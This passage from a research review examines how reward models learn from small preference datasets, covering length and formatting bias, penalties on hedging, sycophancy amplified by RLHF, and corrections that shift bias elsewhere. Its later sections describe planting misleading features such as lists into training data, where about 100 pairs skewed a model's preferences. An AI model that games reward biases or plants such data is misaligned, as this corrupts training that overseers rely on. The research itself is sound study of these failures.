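With a hundred comparisons, ln M is 4.6. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a K of 1.8, so K is the limit and more comparisons wouldn't help. K reaches 4.6 at about 270 responses, and beyond that the number of comparisons is the limit. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 doubles ln M to 9.2 and raises the ceiling by a factor of √2. Taken literally, this means a hundred comparisons provide 71% of the gain available from 10,000.

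The theory's prediction of slow growth should not be taken literally, because its derivation assumes that every possible response has its own reward, drawn independently from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and under this assumption their labels carry no information about any other response. The best strategy is then to pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. Growth is slow because the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly as √(2 ln n).

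The constants that the short formula leaves out matter a lot when M is small. At a hundred comparisons, the upper bound on the gain is 3.3 standard deviations if every response suits every prompt, and 1.5 if a response has a 1% chance of suiting a given prompt. The theory also guarantees that some procedure gets within a constant factor of the bound, but at M = 100 this guarantee applies only if that chance is at least 28%. Responses in this theory have no features, so a label on one answer carries no information about how long or how accurate the next answer should be. The theory therefore can't describe a model that learns length before correctness.

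Real networks do generalise from features, but the formula still fits them well. For the 0.6B model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The gains therefore grow very slowly with M, but the fits for this model are too close to distinguish ln M from √(ln M). With noise-free labels, the results for the two larger models favoured √(ln M).

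The 0.6B curve shows no sign of a threshold at 2,000 comparisons. Its ten points are evenly spaced in √(ln M), so about three of them fall at or below 2,000. If the gain had been flat over those three points and then risen steadily, a straight line would have explained about 96% of the variation. For the 4B model, a straight line explained 97.2%, which is close to that level, so the case against a threshold is weaker.

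The smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covers just two prompts, because every prompt contributed 300 pairs. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the model trained on this dataset received only one update. The number of prompts grew in proportion to the number of comparisons, so we can't tell from the curve how much of the gain came from each. A hundred comparisons collected this way would all be between answers to one prompt, and a model might learn to rank those answers for reasons that don't apply to any other prompt. Most people would instead spread a hundred comparisons over many prompts, and we can infer little from the formula about how well that would work.

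### A head start from forum votes

In both experiments, the reward models started from base models with no previous training on comparisons. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage before fine-tuning, which they called preference model pretraining. They built about 8 million comparisons from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia edits that reverted vandalism. After training the models on these, they fine-tuned them on small datasets about other subjects: summaries, plausible endings for short texts, and five kinds of ethical judgement.

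With 500 comparisons for fine-tuning, an extra stage of pretraining on forum votes significantly improved accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters and had no effect on smaller ones. With 5,000, it still helped the large models, but less. The extra stage therefore mainly raises the left end of the learning curve, which includes the first hundred comparisons.

The format of the forum data also mattered. Askell and colleagues got better results by teaching the model separately that answer A is good and answer B is bad than by teaching it that A beats B. This improved accuracy by 5 percentage points at 500 comparisons and 2 points at 5,000. They suspected that ranked pretraining gives a model a detailed order that it then has to unlearn. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 two-letter symbols and pretrained models on scrambled versions of it. The more scrambled the version,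 the more comparisons a model needed to learn the true order. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, a pretrained model needed more comparisons than one with no pretraining.

In another experiment, Askell and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on forum comparisons did better than an ordinary base model when fine-tuned on few comparisons, but worse when fine-tuned on many. The advantage lasted if the pretraining also included predicting the text of the better answer word by word. They hypothesise that a model trained on comparisons alone tends to learn "trivial" features such as length and word frequencies. If they are right, the model pretrained only on comparisons was more accurate at small data sizes because it relied on worse features.

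### Fifteen million comparisons

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested forum pretraining at a much larger scale, training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million comparisons from Stack Exchange. It tracked their loss on twelve other test sets during training, and the results depended on what each test measured.

On tests that pair a sound answer with a well-written one that contains a planted error or misses the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. Other tests have a checkable right answer in code, mathematics or factual knowledge. The 72B model improved on all of these, while the 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any. On tests based only on which answer people or GPT-4 preferred, the loss soon stopped falling at all three sizes, and sometimes rose.

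Wang and colleagues think differences in style preference explain part of this last result. Their models rewarded length and formatting less as training went on, while the crowdsourced and GPT-4 labels used in some tests still favoured both. Correcting for style changed the results considerably on those tests, but hardly at all on a test labelled by carefully trained people. Even after the correction, more training data didn't help, and the team hasn't settled on a reason.

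The 72B model's training loss also fell abruptly after about 12.6 million comparisons, just as the gradients briefly spiked in size. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. The model saw each comparison only once, so it can't have memorised repeated examples. But this happened once, in one run, and a drop in training loss doesn't show what the model learned.

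For anyone with a small dataset, the fine-tuning results are more useful. The team fine-tuned the 72B model on three public preference datasets, with and without the forum pretraining. This table gives the accuracy without it and then with it, after a correction for style:

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes its tests | 70.5% → 78.8% | 75.0% → 79.5% | 82.3% → 82.4% |
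| Mathematics | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Good-looking but wrong answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |
| Human choices in Chatbot Arena | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |

On all four tests, 7,000 comparisons with pretraining beat 100,000 without it. The three datasets differ in content as well as size, so the columns don't form a clean learning curve, but pretraining clearly helps most with the smallest dataset. If that trend holds for even smaller datasets, pretraining should help more still with a hundred comparisons.

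### Learning one person's preferences

Models of a single person's preferences come closest to learning from only a hundred comparisons, because few people have the patience to label more. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model with 8 billion parameters that adapts to each user from a few of their choices. Its accuracy was 59.8% with one comparison per user, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. So few comparisons can help because the model has already learned from many other users what a good answer is, and uses them only to estimate what this user prefers.

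A hundred comparisons can be enough to train a model from scratch if the problem is small. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), participants compared vibration patterns, and a Gaussian process (a statistical model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are) learned each person's preferences. Within 40 rounds, it predicted 92.3% of held-out choices correctly. This result doesn't carry over to text, because two essays differ in far more ways than two vibrations do.

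*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well text reward models based on Llama-2-7B adapt to a new user from 30, 100 and 300 comparisons. Methods that train the model to adapt to many different users worked better for new ones. For users with more data, training a separate model for each person was a strong baseline, and sharing information between users improved on it by up to 6%. Most of the users were simulated, which probably inflates the results for all the methods, because a simulated user's choices are always consistent.

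One of their datasets simulates users with opposite tastes in expertise, detail and style. The majority's choice matches any one user's choice only 51% to 59% of the time. A model that learned the majority's preferences perfectly would therefore do little better than guessing for that user, and pooling more comparisons from the same users wouldn't help.

The opposite problem arises when a hundred comparisons from one person have to represent everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a bound on how far a model's loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. If m people label n comparisons each, the main term of the bound is proportional to the square root of

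(variation within a person) / (m × n) + (variation between people) / m

The first part of the bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, but the second shrinks only as the number of people grows. For a fixed total of a hundred comparisons, the bound is tightest when a hundred people label one each.

Barreto and colleagues also propose a way to fit a reward model to an individual user. Their network learns a set of general features from many people's comparisons. For a new user, they freeze these features and fit only a weight for each one. The task is then to fit the small linear model from the theory section, for which a few comparisons can be enough.

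### Why 2,000 is not a constant

A reward model can evidently be useful after three comparisons or close to useless after 2,000. The threshold that Gao and colleagues found is specific to their combination of base models, training method, labels and measure of success.

Such a threshold depends heavily on how quickly accuracy grows with the dataset. Over much of a learning curve, accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of comparisons doubles. For the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, the gain was about 1.1 points per doubling. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) found average gains of between 2.4 and 4.7 points, depending on the model, for a dataset of safety comparisons called SafeRLHF. Suppose that a hypothetical reward model reaches 70% at 64,000 comparisons. Extending the line back to 50%, the accuracy of guessing, gives a threshold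 of 2,000 comparisons if the model gained 4 points per doubling, but only about 60 if it gained 2. A real curve would flatten gradually as it approached 50%. Shen and colleagues also found that larger models gained less from each doubling, which makes sense if they had already learned more from the first few comparisons.

The number of comparisons in a dataset is a poor measure of how much a reward model can learn from it. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF could give a higher score on the benchmark RewardBench than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For most datasets and tasks, adding more comparisons from the same source didn't improve the benchmark results. The researchers therefore suggest that publishers of preference datasets report how much better a model performs when trained on the whole set than on 10%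 to 25% of it.

They also tested how much label noise a dataset can tolerate. With 30% of the labels flipped, their reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The noise moved the predicted probabilities towards 50% but rarely to the wrong side of it. A dataset of only a hundred comparisons would tolerate much less noise, because it has fewer labels to average it out. If longer answers win 59.6% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels reduces this to 53.8%, and the number of comparisons needed before the expected lead reaches two standard errors rises from about 105 to about 670.

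Which responses get compared matters too. Shen and colleagues trained only on pairs of clearly different responses, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. This often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to larger ones. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a theory in which learning from a limited dataset depends on the margin between the two responses and on how well the comparisons connect different responses. A hundred comparisons could involve 200 responses that each appear once, or nearly all the 105 possible pairings of 15 responses. Aouad and colleagues used the first kind of design in their experiments and the second in their proof.

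Which training method scores higher can depend on the size of the dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares the standard Bradley-Terry loss with a method that also learns how strong each preference is. One version of the new method scored 3 points higher than the standard loss with all the data, but 3 points lower with a tenth of it.

### What an average hides

A learning curve shows how often a reward model is right, but not why. Wang and colleagues split their validation data into comparisons where people had preferred the longer answer and comparisons where they had preferred the shorter one. Very early in training, the model got 82% of the first group right and only 57% of the second. Each update used about 10,000 comparisons, so the model had already been trained on at least that many. As training continued, accuracy stayed roughly the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second,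 so nearly all the later growth in average accuracy came from comparisons where people had preferred the shorter answer.

People preferred the longer answer somewhat more than half the time in this data, so some reliance on length was justified. But the model's choices followed length more closely than the human labels did, and this gap shrank with more data and in larger models.

The average alone would have hidden this difference. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, an accuracy of 82% on those comparisons and 57% on the rest averages to 72%. A model that was right 72% of the time in both groups would have the same average but be much safer to use for choosing between answers of different lengths. Telling two such models apart doesn't take much data. With a hundred test comparisons, 60 of them won by the longer answer, a 25-point gap between the groups is about 2.7 standard errors.

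## Length and style in reward models trained on ordinary data

In WorldPM, the reward models' scores correlated with length more strongly than the human labels did. Singhal and colleagues had reported the same mismatch two years earlier and tried to find its cause. They trained Llama-7B reward models on three public datasets of about 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons each, without planting anything in the data, so their results describe models trained on far more than a hundred comparisons.

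### A weak rule and a strong correlation

The labels in the three datasets come from different sources. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the answer with more upvotes on Stack Exchange counts as the better one. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one it wrote under instructions to be unhelpful counts as the worse one.

The longer answer wins 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD, but for reward models trained on these datasets, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues measured these correlations within sets of eight new responses to the same prompt, so they aren't inflated by some questions needing longer answers than others.

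The correlation of 0.72 and the win rate of 55.7% measure different things. The win rate measures how well length predicts which answer is preferred. The correlation squared gives the share of the variation in the reward model's scores that goes along with length, about 52% for WebGPT. A reward model that had learned only a slight, justified preference for longer answers would have a correlation close to 1, because nothing else would affect its scores. A high correlation can therefore mean that the model overrates length or that it has learned little else.

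The WebGPT reward model seems to have learned little besides length. It was right 61.5% of the time, only 5.8 points better than always picking the longer answer. The RLCD model seems to have learned more, since it reached 80%, about 17 points better than the length rule, though its scores still correlated with length at 0.67.

The reward models' preference for longer answers had a large effect on language models trained with them. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token buckets by length and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. Improvement among answers of similar length accounted for 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

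A further experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Against the original language model, the model trained with this formula won 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but they didn't choose on length alone. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones produced with the length formula.

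### Confident mistakes

Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training examples to find out how reward models come to rely on length. They trained a reward model for five passes over the data and, at each pass, recorded the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. For most examples the average difference stayed near zero, so the model was still close to guessing on comparisons it had already trained on several times.

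They then grouped the examples by this average difference and calculated how often people preferred the longer answer in each group. This share rose almost linearly with the average difference. People had usually preferred the longer answer when the model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong. In the latter cases, the model had followed the length rule and chosen the longer answer.

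The team suspected that a small set of easy examples, in which choosing by length gives the right answer, dominates training. The plot alone can't establish this, because any model whose score depends mainly on length will have its largest score differences, right or wrong, where the lengths differ most. The team also tested this by training new models on roughly the half of the data with low confidence. The correlation with length fell to 0.31 on Stack, but was still 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD. On at least those two datasets, the easy examples can't be the whole cause.

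The team left the first pass through the data out of these averages to reduce noise. That pass includes the first hundred comparisons and, even in the smallest dataset, about 18,000 others. The analysis therefore shows which examples are easy for a reward model after it has trained on the whole dataset once, but doesn't directly show what it learns early on.

The same pattern appears on comparisons that a model has never seen. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained two reward models for one pass on 30,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Both were right about 81% of the time when people had preferred the longer answer. When people had preferred the shorter one, the model built on Qwen2.5-7B was right 57% of the time, and the one built on Gemma2-9B only 48%, about two standard errors below chance.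 Fazla and Hashemi's theory predicts below-chance accuracy on such exceptions early in training, and the Gemma2-9B model showed it after 30,000 comparisons. Both models had the same data and training settings, so the nine-point difference probably comes from the base models, although one run of each can't rule out chance.

### Taking length out of the labels

If reward models learn to prefer longer answers because those answers win more often, removing that advantage should remove the preference. Singhal and colleagues grouped comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded some until longer and shorter answers won equally often in each group. Separately, they added 25% more comparisons, each of which ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a preferred answer to a different question.

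| Training data | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation | Stack: accuracy, correlation | RLCD: accuracy, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing gave a different result on each dataset. On Stack, it removed the correlation, and the model was still right on 61.9% of 10,000 test comparisons, so it had learned things about technical answers unrelated to their length. A language model trained on this reward wrote shorter answers than it had before RLHF (148 tokens instead of 203), and the simulated judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

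On WebGPT, the model trained with the length correlation removed was right on 52.6% of about 1,600 test comparisons, only two standard errors above guessing. The original model was right on 61.5%, so it must have learned something useful besides length that the balanced model didn't. To see why, suppose that length and whatever the balanced model learned were two independent clues, each picking one of the answers. Length is the stronger clue, so the best way to combine them would be to follow length whenever they disagreed, and that would be right only 55.7% of the time.

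Lost data is an unlikely reason, since balancing WebGPT requires discarding only about 11% of the comparisons. A more plausible reason is that some good properties come with length. Answers with more facts are usually longer, so once longer answers stop winning more often, the evidence in favour of facts gets weaker too. The team also noticed that training took longer to converge on some of the altered datasets, though they don't say which ones. This would be expected if length had been a quick way to lower the loss.

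On RLCD, the labels no longer favoured longer answers, but the reward model still gave them higher scores. The model may have inherited a preference for length from Llama, or it may not use length at all. Balancing equalises the lengths in the training pairs, but not in the eight new responses on which the team measured the correlation. If the longer responses also contain more of what makes an answer helpful, a model that scores only helpfulness will still score them higher. Padding the responses without adding content would distinguish between these explanations.

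Adding mismatched answers was the only change to the data that weakened the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. In the theory section's terms, relevance to the question is highly predictive in these comparisons and differs in every one, so it competes with length for the early updates. The added comparisons may also counteract the preference for length by accident, because the winner is always an answer that was rejected in the original data, and rejected answers tend to be shorter than preferred ones.

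When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, the correlation between reward and length was about −0.3. The harmless response to a dangerous request is often a short refusal. The direction of a reward model's length preference therefore appears to depend on the data, and the preference for long text in the other three datasets is at least partly a dataset confound.

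### Newer models and a correction inside the network

Developers have known about length bias for years and now select their data to counteract it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this has worked, using four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model from before the chatbot era. Three of the recent models are from Liu and colleagues' Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and the fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI.

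For each school-level maths problem, the team collected a correct answer and a wrong one, both about 180 words long. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 480 words. A reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often at either length.

The team also tried to remove each bias after training. For length, they took the network's internal state at the end of each response and averaged it over verbose answers and over concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. Before the last layer calculates the score, they replace the state h with

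h − (p · h) p

This removes the state's component along p. Because the last layer is linear, the score can no longer depend on that direction. The same method works for other properties, given examples with and without them, and a few hundred examples were usually enough.

To measure how models respond to uncertainty, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. The table shows accuracy on maths with each version of the correct answer, and the average drop in accuracy across four question sets when only the correct answer included the hedge.

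| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, corrected | Points lost to hedging, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 |

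DeBERTa shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones of the same length, and its 83.7% score on verbose answers came entirely from their length. Deleting the length direction reduced that score to chance. The four recent models have the opposite bias and often prefer a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to data that developers had curated against verbosity. The correction recovered most of the loss in three of the four models and made no significant difference to the fourth, the Llama-based Skywork model.

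All five reward models penalised hedging on average. When an answer was wrong, the version that admitted doubt should have scored higher, but on the maths questions the Llama-based Skywork model scored it higher less than 1% of the time. The correction raised this to 60% and nearly eliminated the average penalty in every model.

Position bias was harder to correct. In a multiple-choice question, moving the correct option from A to D shouldn't affect the reward for choosing it. On maths questions, the correction reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3, but the Llama-based Skywork model's barely changed, going from 7.6 to 7.7. The corrections didn't lower accuracy much elsewhere. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 was 70.1% without a correction and 69.3% with the length correction.

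The team also measured a subtler kind of style by calculating how much more probable each response was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlating this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but some for individual language models had magnitudes between 0.2 and 0.4. If the compression account is right, a reward model learns such complicated habits only from a large dataset. The team tested only finished reward models, so it is unknown whether they learned these habits late in training.

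### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Fein and colleagues tested each reward model for it on questions where the model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. DeBERTa preferred the user's wrong answer 63% of the time and the Allen Institute model 58%. The rates for the three Skywork models ranged from 24% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version to 43% for the 0.6-billion one. These three models share a training pipeline, so size or base model presumably explains the difference.

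Whenever deleting a direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also had a harmful side effect, such as less agreement with correct ones. That makes sense, because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, and the network seems to represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used prompts that each contained a false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. When they picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy increased with the number of candidates on those prompts and decreased on the rest.

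They also found that, with unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry reward model would favour agreement on a given prompt exactly when the average log-odds of an endorsing response beating a correcting one is positive. This average can favour the type of response that loses the majority vote. Suppose labelers prefer the endorsing response 55% of the time in 95% of pairs, but in the other 5% the endorsement is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. The average is 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 4.60 = −0.04, so the reward model slightly favours correction even though endorsement wins 52% of all votes.

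In this account, sycophancy is a confound that labelers introduce into the dataset. With only a hundred comparisons, sampling is also a problem, because few of them will compare an endorsement with a correction, and the rare pairs with lopsided votes, which determine the sign in the example, may not appear.

### When correcting one bias feeds another

Spurious features correlate with one another, so penalizing one can make exploiting another more rewarding. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this in RLHF. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rewards from the Llama-based Skywork model, with no penalty, a moderate penalty or a strong penalty on each token. They ran each setting four times.

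| Penalty per 100 tokens | Answer length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Accuracy on trivia questions | Accuracy on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and got many more trivia questions wrong. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, RLHF left confidence and trivia accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused both problems. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that it removed hedges, which add words and already get lower scores from the reward model.

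The explanation fits the hedging results in *One Bias After Another*, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from worse answers, and a missing hedge doesn't obviously make an answer wrong. The 95% interval for accuracy under the strong penalty is wide (29% to 52%). This reward model also already scored wordy maths answers too low, so the penalty may partly have corrected for a bias the model no longer had. The team used one reward model, one language model and one set of prompts, and didn't check directly whether confidence had come to matter more to the reward.

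They also found that a published length correction can succeed by its own measure but fail in use. The method estimates how reward rises with length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts that trend. On open-ended prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models now preferred shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original bias. The pooled correlation mixes differences between questions with differences between answers, but a reward model that picks the best answer only compares answers to one question.

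Better test sets won't entirely solve this. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, changing only the language model that will train on the reward is enough to produce all three outcomes, while the reward model, the correction and all the test results stay the same. Confirming that a correction worked therefore requires running the optimisation and checking what changed besides length. None of the 30 published works on mitigation they surveyed reported enough to confirm a success.

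### How much should length count?

Some extra length is useful, so a correction for length bias can remove too much of a reward model's preference for longer responses. Zhao and colleagues concede this about their own method, which trains a reward model until its scores no longer correlate with a curve fitted to length. They write that people often favour more detailed responses, and that whether the correlation should be zero is an open question.

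After the correction, the Gemma-based model's accuracy rose from 48% to 66% where people had preferred the shorter answer, and fell from 81% to 69% where they had preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the corrected model relied on something other than length that predicted people's choices just as well, and that the original had made little use of. But if length had been mere noise, removing it should have clearly improved overall accuracy.

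They also found that reward rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore overcorrect the scores of long answers by subtracting a bonus they never received.

Other methods leave much of the correlation between length and reward in place. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the best of several corrections for models trained on Skywork data still left a correlation of 0.468. Nobody can say whether that is too high without a measure of how much length should matter. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which describes a way to learn rewards from examples of expert writing, similarly points out that matching what experts write doesn't require making length irrelevant.

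The maths test in *One Bias After Another* avoids this difficulty by holding correctness fixed. A reader may reasonably prefer 170 words to 480, but can hardly justify preferring a wrong answer to a long-winded correct one. Open-ended questions have no correct answer to compare against. Wang and colleagues checked whether the model follows length more closely than its labelers do, which is probably the best available standard for such questions.

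### Reading the order from a finished model

The fact that a length bias is common in finished reward models doesn't show that they learn it first. In the linear model from the theory section, the loss has a single minimum whenever the best weights are finite and no feature duplicates another. Training to convergence then gives the same weights whichever feature grew first, so the final length weight of 0.39 doesn't show the order. Neural networks can end up with many different weights, so their training history may affect the result, but a strong preference for length could still date from the first ten updates, build up over thousands, or come from the base model. Similarly, the recent models that penalize verbosity may have favored length at first and then unlearned that preference, or their curated data may have taught them to penalize length from the start.

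Finished models offer clues about availability, or how easily a feature can be read from the internal state. A few hundred examples were enough to find a direction for length or hedging, and in theory features that are this easy to read tend to get large early updates. But training changes the internal state as well as the last layer, so it may have made these directions easier to find. To use this as evidence about the first hundred comparisons, researchers would have to look for the same directions in the base model, before any training on comparisons.

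Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters that they trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In a linear fit, length explained much more of the variation in the implied reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more at every size when the training settings kept the model close to its starting point. They suggest that models rely on simpler features when they have limited capacity or limited room to change. This may also apply to a reward model after a hundred comparisons, since it has moved only a little from where it started. The analogy is imperfect because the DPO models were restrained by a setting throughout training and saw far more than a hundred comparisons.

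In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) based their method on the assumption that a preference for length is quick to learn. They trained a small model alongside the main reward model to learn this preference, then discarded it. The small model had a higher learning rate and noise added to its input to obscure the text's meaning. The main model's rewards varied less with length afterwards, which is consistent with the assumption, but the team didn't measure which model learned length first or when.

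Direct evidence would require saving a copy of the reward model every few updates from the start of training, then testing each copy separately on comparisons won by longer answers and on those won by shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues used only a few comparisons per update, so saving copies this way in a run like theirs would have produced many within the first hundred comparisons.

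## Experiments that plant a misleading feature in the data

Saving many copies of a reward model during training would show when it starts to favour long answers, but not whether it responds to their length or to the extra facts they tend to contain. An experimenter can separate these causes by planting a feature in the training data. If the experimenter adds a phrase to randomly chosen responses, the phrase is unrelated to anything else in them. The experimenter then trains one model on data with the phrase and another on the same data without it. Apart from chance variation between training runs, any difference in how the two models score the phrase comes from the comparisons that contain it.

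An experimenter who plants a misleading feature knows how many comparisons contain it and how often the response containing it is preferred. But most planted features are fixed strings of characters, which are among the easiest features for a network to detect. A network may need far more examples to learn a kind of flattery that can be worded in many ways.

### A hundred lists among thousands of other comparisons

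The planting experiment closest to a hundred comparisons is about formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt. They kept 71,600 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, then deleted the pairs that contained the format under study. To make the planted pairs, they took answers containing a list or bold text, removed the formatting from a copy of each, and labelled the formatted version as preferred. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the mixture for one pass, with 128 comparisons per update.

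For each format, they tested the reward models on 200 pairs made in the same way. A model with no bias for or against the format would score the formatted version higher 50% of the time.

| Planted pairs | Approximate number | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
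| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

Zhang and colleagues give only percentages, so the numbers in the second column are inferred. The percentages come to almost exactly 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 pairs if the base is 71,600. The base may instead be the dataset after deletion, whose size they don't give. In a later run, deleting every pair with bold text or a list removed 57% of the data, which would leave about 31,000 pairs. The smallest dose, 0.14%, would be only 43 pairs on that base, so it was probably 100 pairs but possibly fewer.

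With 100 list pairs, the smallest number tested, the preference for lists rose by 20.5 points, more than four standard errors. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 added only another 8 points. With 100 bold pairs, the preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 61%. That rise is within the noise, because each percentage near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points with 200 test pairs. Even the 66% at 250 pairs is less than two standard errors above the starting point, if we treat the two results as independent. The preference for bold text then jumped to 88% at 500 pairs, well above the figure for lists.

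Nobody has explained the jump. Removing a list changes line breaks and numbering throughout an answer, while removing bold text may delete only a few asterisks, so lists may shift the network's internal state more and get larger early updates. That could explain why lists were ahead at a hundred pairs, but not why bold text overtook them. When Zhang and colleagues planted both formats in equal numbers, the bias toward bold text dominated, so they used twice as many list pairs in their combined run. That run produced preferences of 83% for bold text and 80% for lists. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so some of the unevenness may be chance.

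### Why a clean pair counts for more than an ordinary one

A hundred ordinary comparisons would probably not have had this effect. In the linear model from the theory section, a feature's first update depends on its average difference, which is 1 for the planted pairs. In the Skywork sample, lists beat unstructured answers 65.5% of the time, so the average difference is only 0.31. A hundred planted pairs therefore move the weight on lists as far as about 320 ordinary pairs that compare a list with an unstructured answer, and many ordinary pairs contain no list.

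The answers in an ordinary pair also differ in length, tone and content, and the network attributes part of the label to each of these differences. In a planted pair only the formatting differs, so the network can lower the loss only by scoring the formatting. Until it does, the pair keeps its initial influence on the updates, whereas an ordinary pair loses influence as soon as the network can predict its label from another feature.

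The percentages in the table also understate the importance of the planted pairs. Because Zhang and colleagues had deleted the formatted answers, the planted pairs were the only direct evidence about lists in the dataset, and all of them favoured lists. Another hundred pairs would have had much less influence in a dataset with thousands of ordinary list comparisons.

The result shows how sensitive a reward model can be to a hundred comparisons of one kind inside a large dataset, but not what a model learns from a hundred comparisons alone. The other comparisons were training the output layer at the same time, and the planted pairs were scattered over roughly 240 to 560 updates, depending on how many ordinary pairs were left. On their own, a hundred pairs would fit into a single update, which might have changed the model very little at the learning rate used here. The test was also easy, because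 its pairs came from the same procedure as the planted ones.

### A preference without examples

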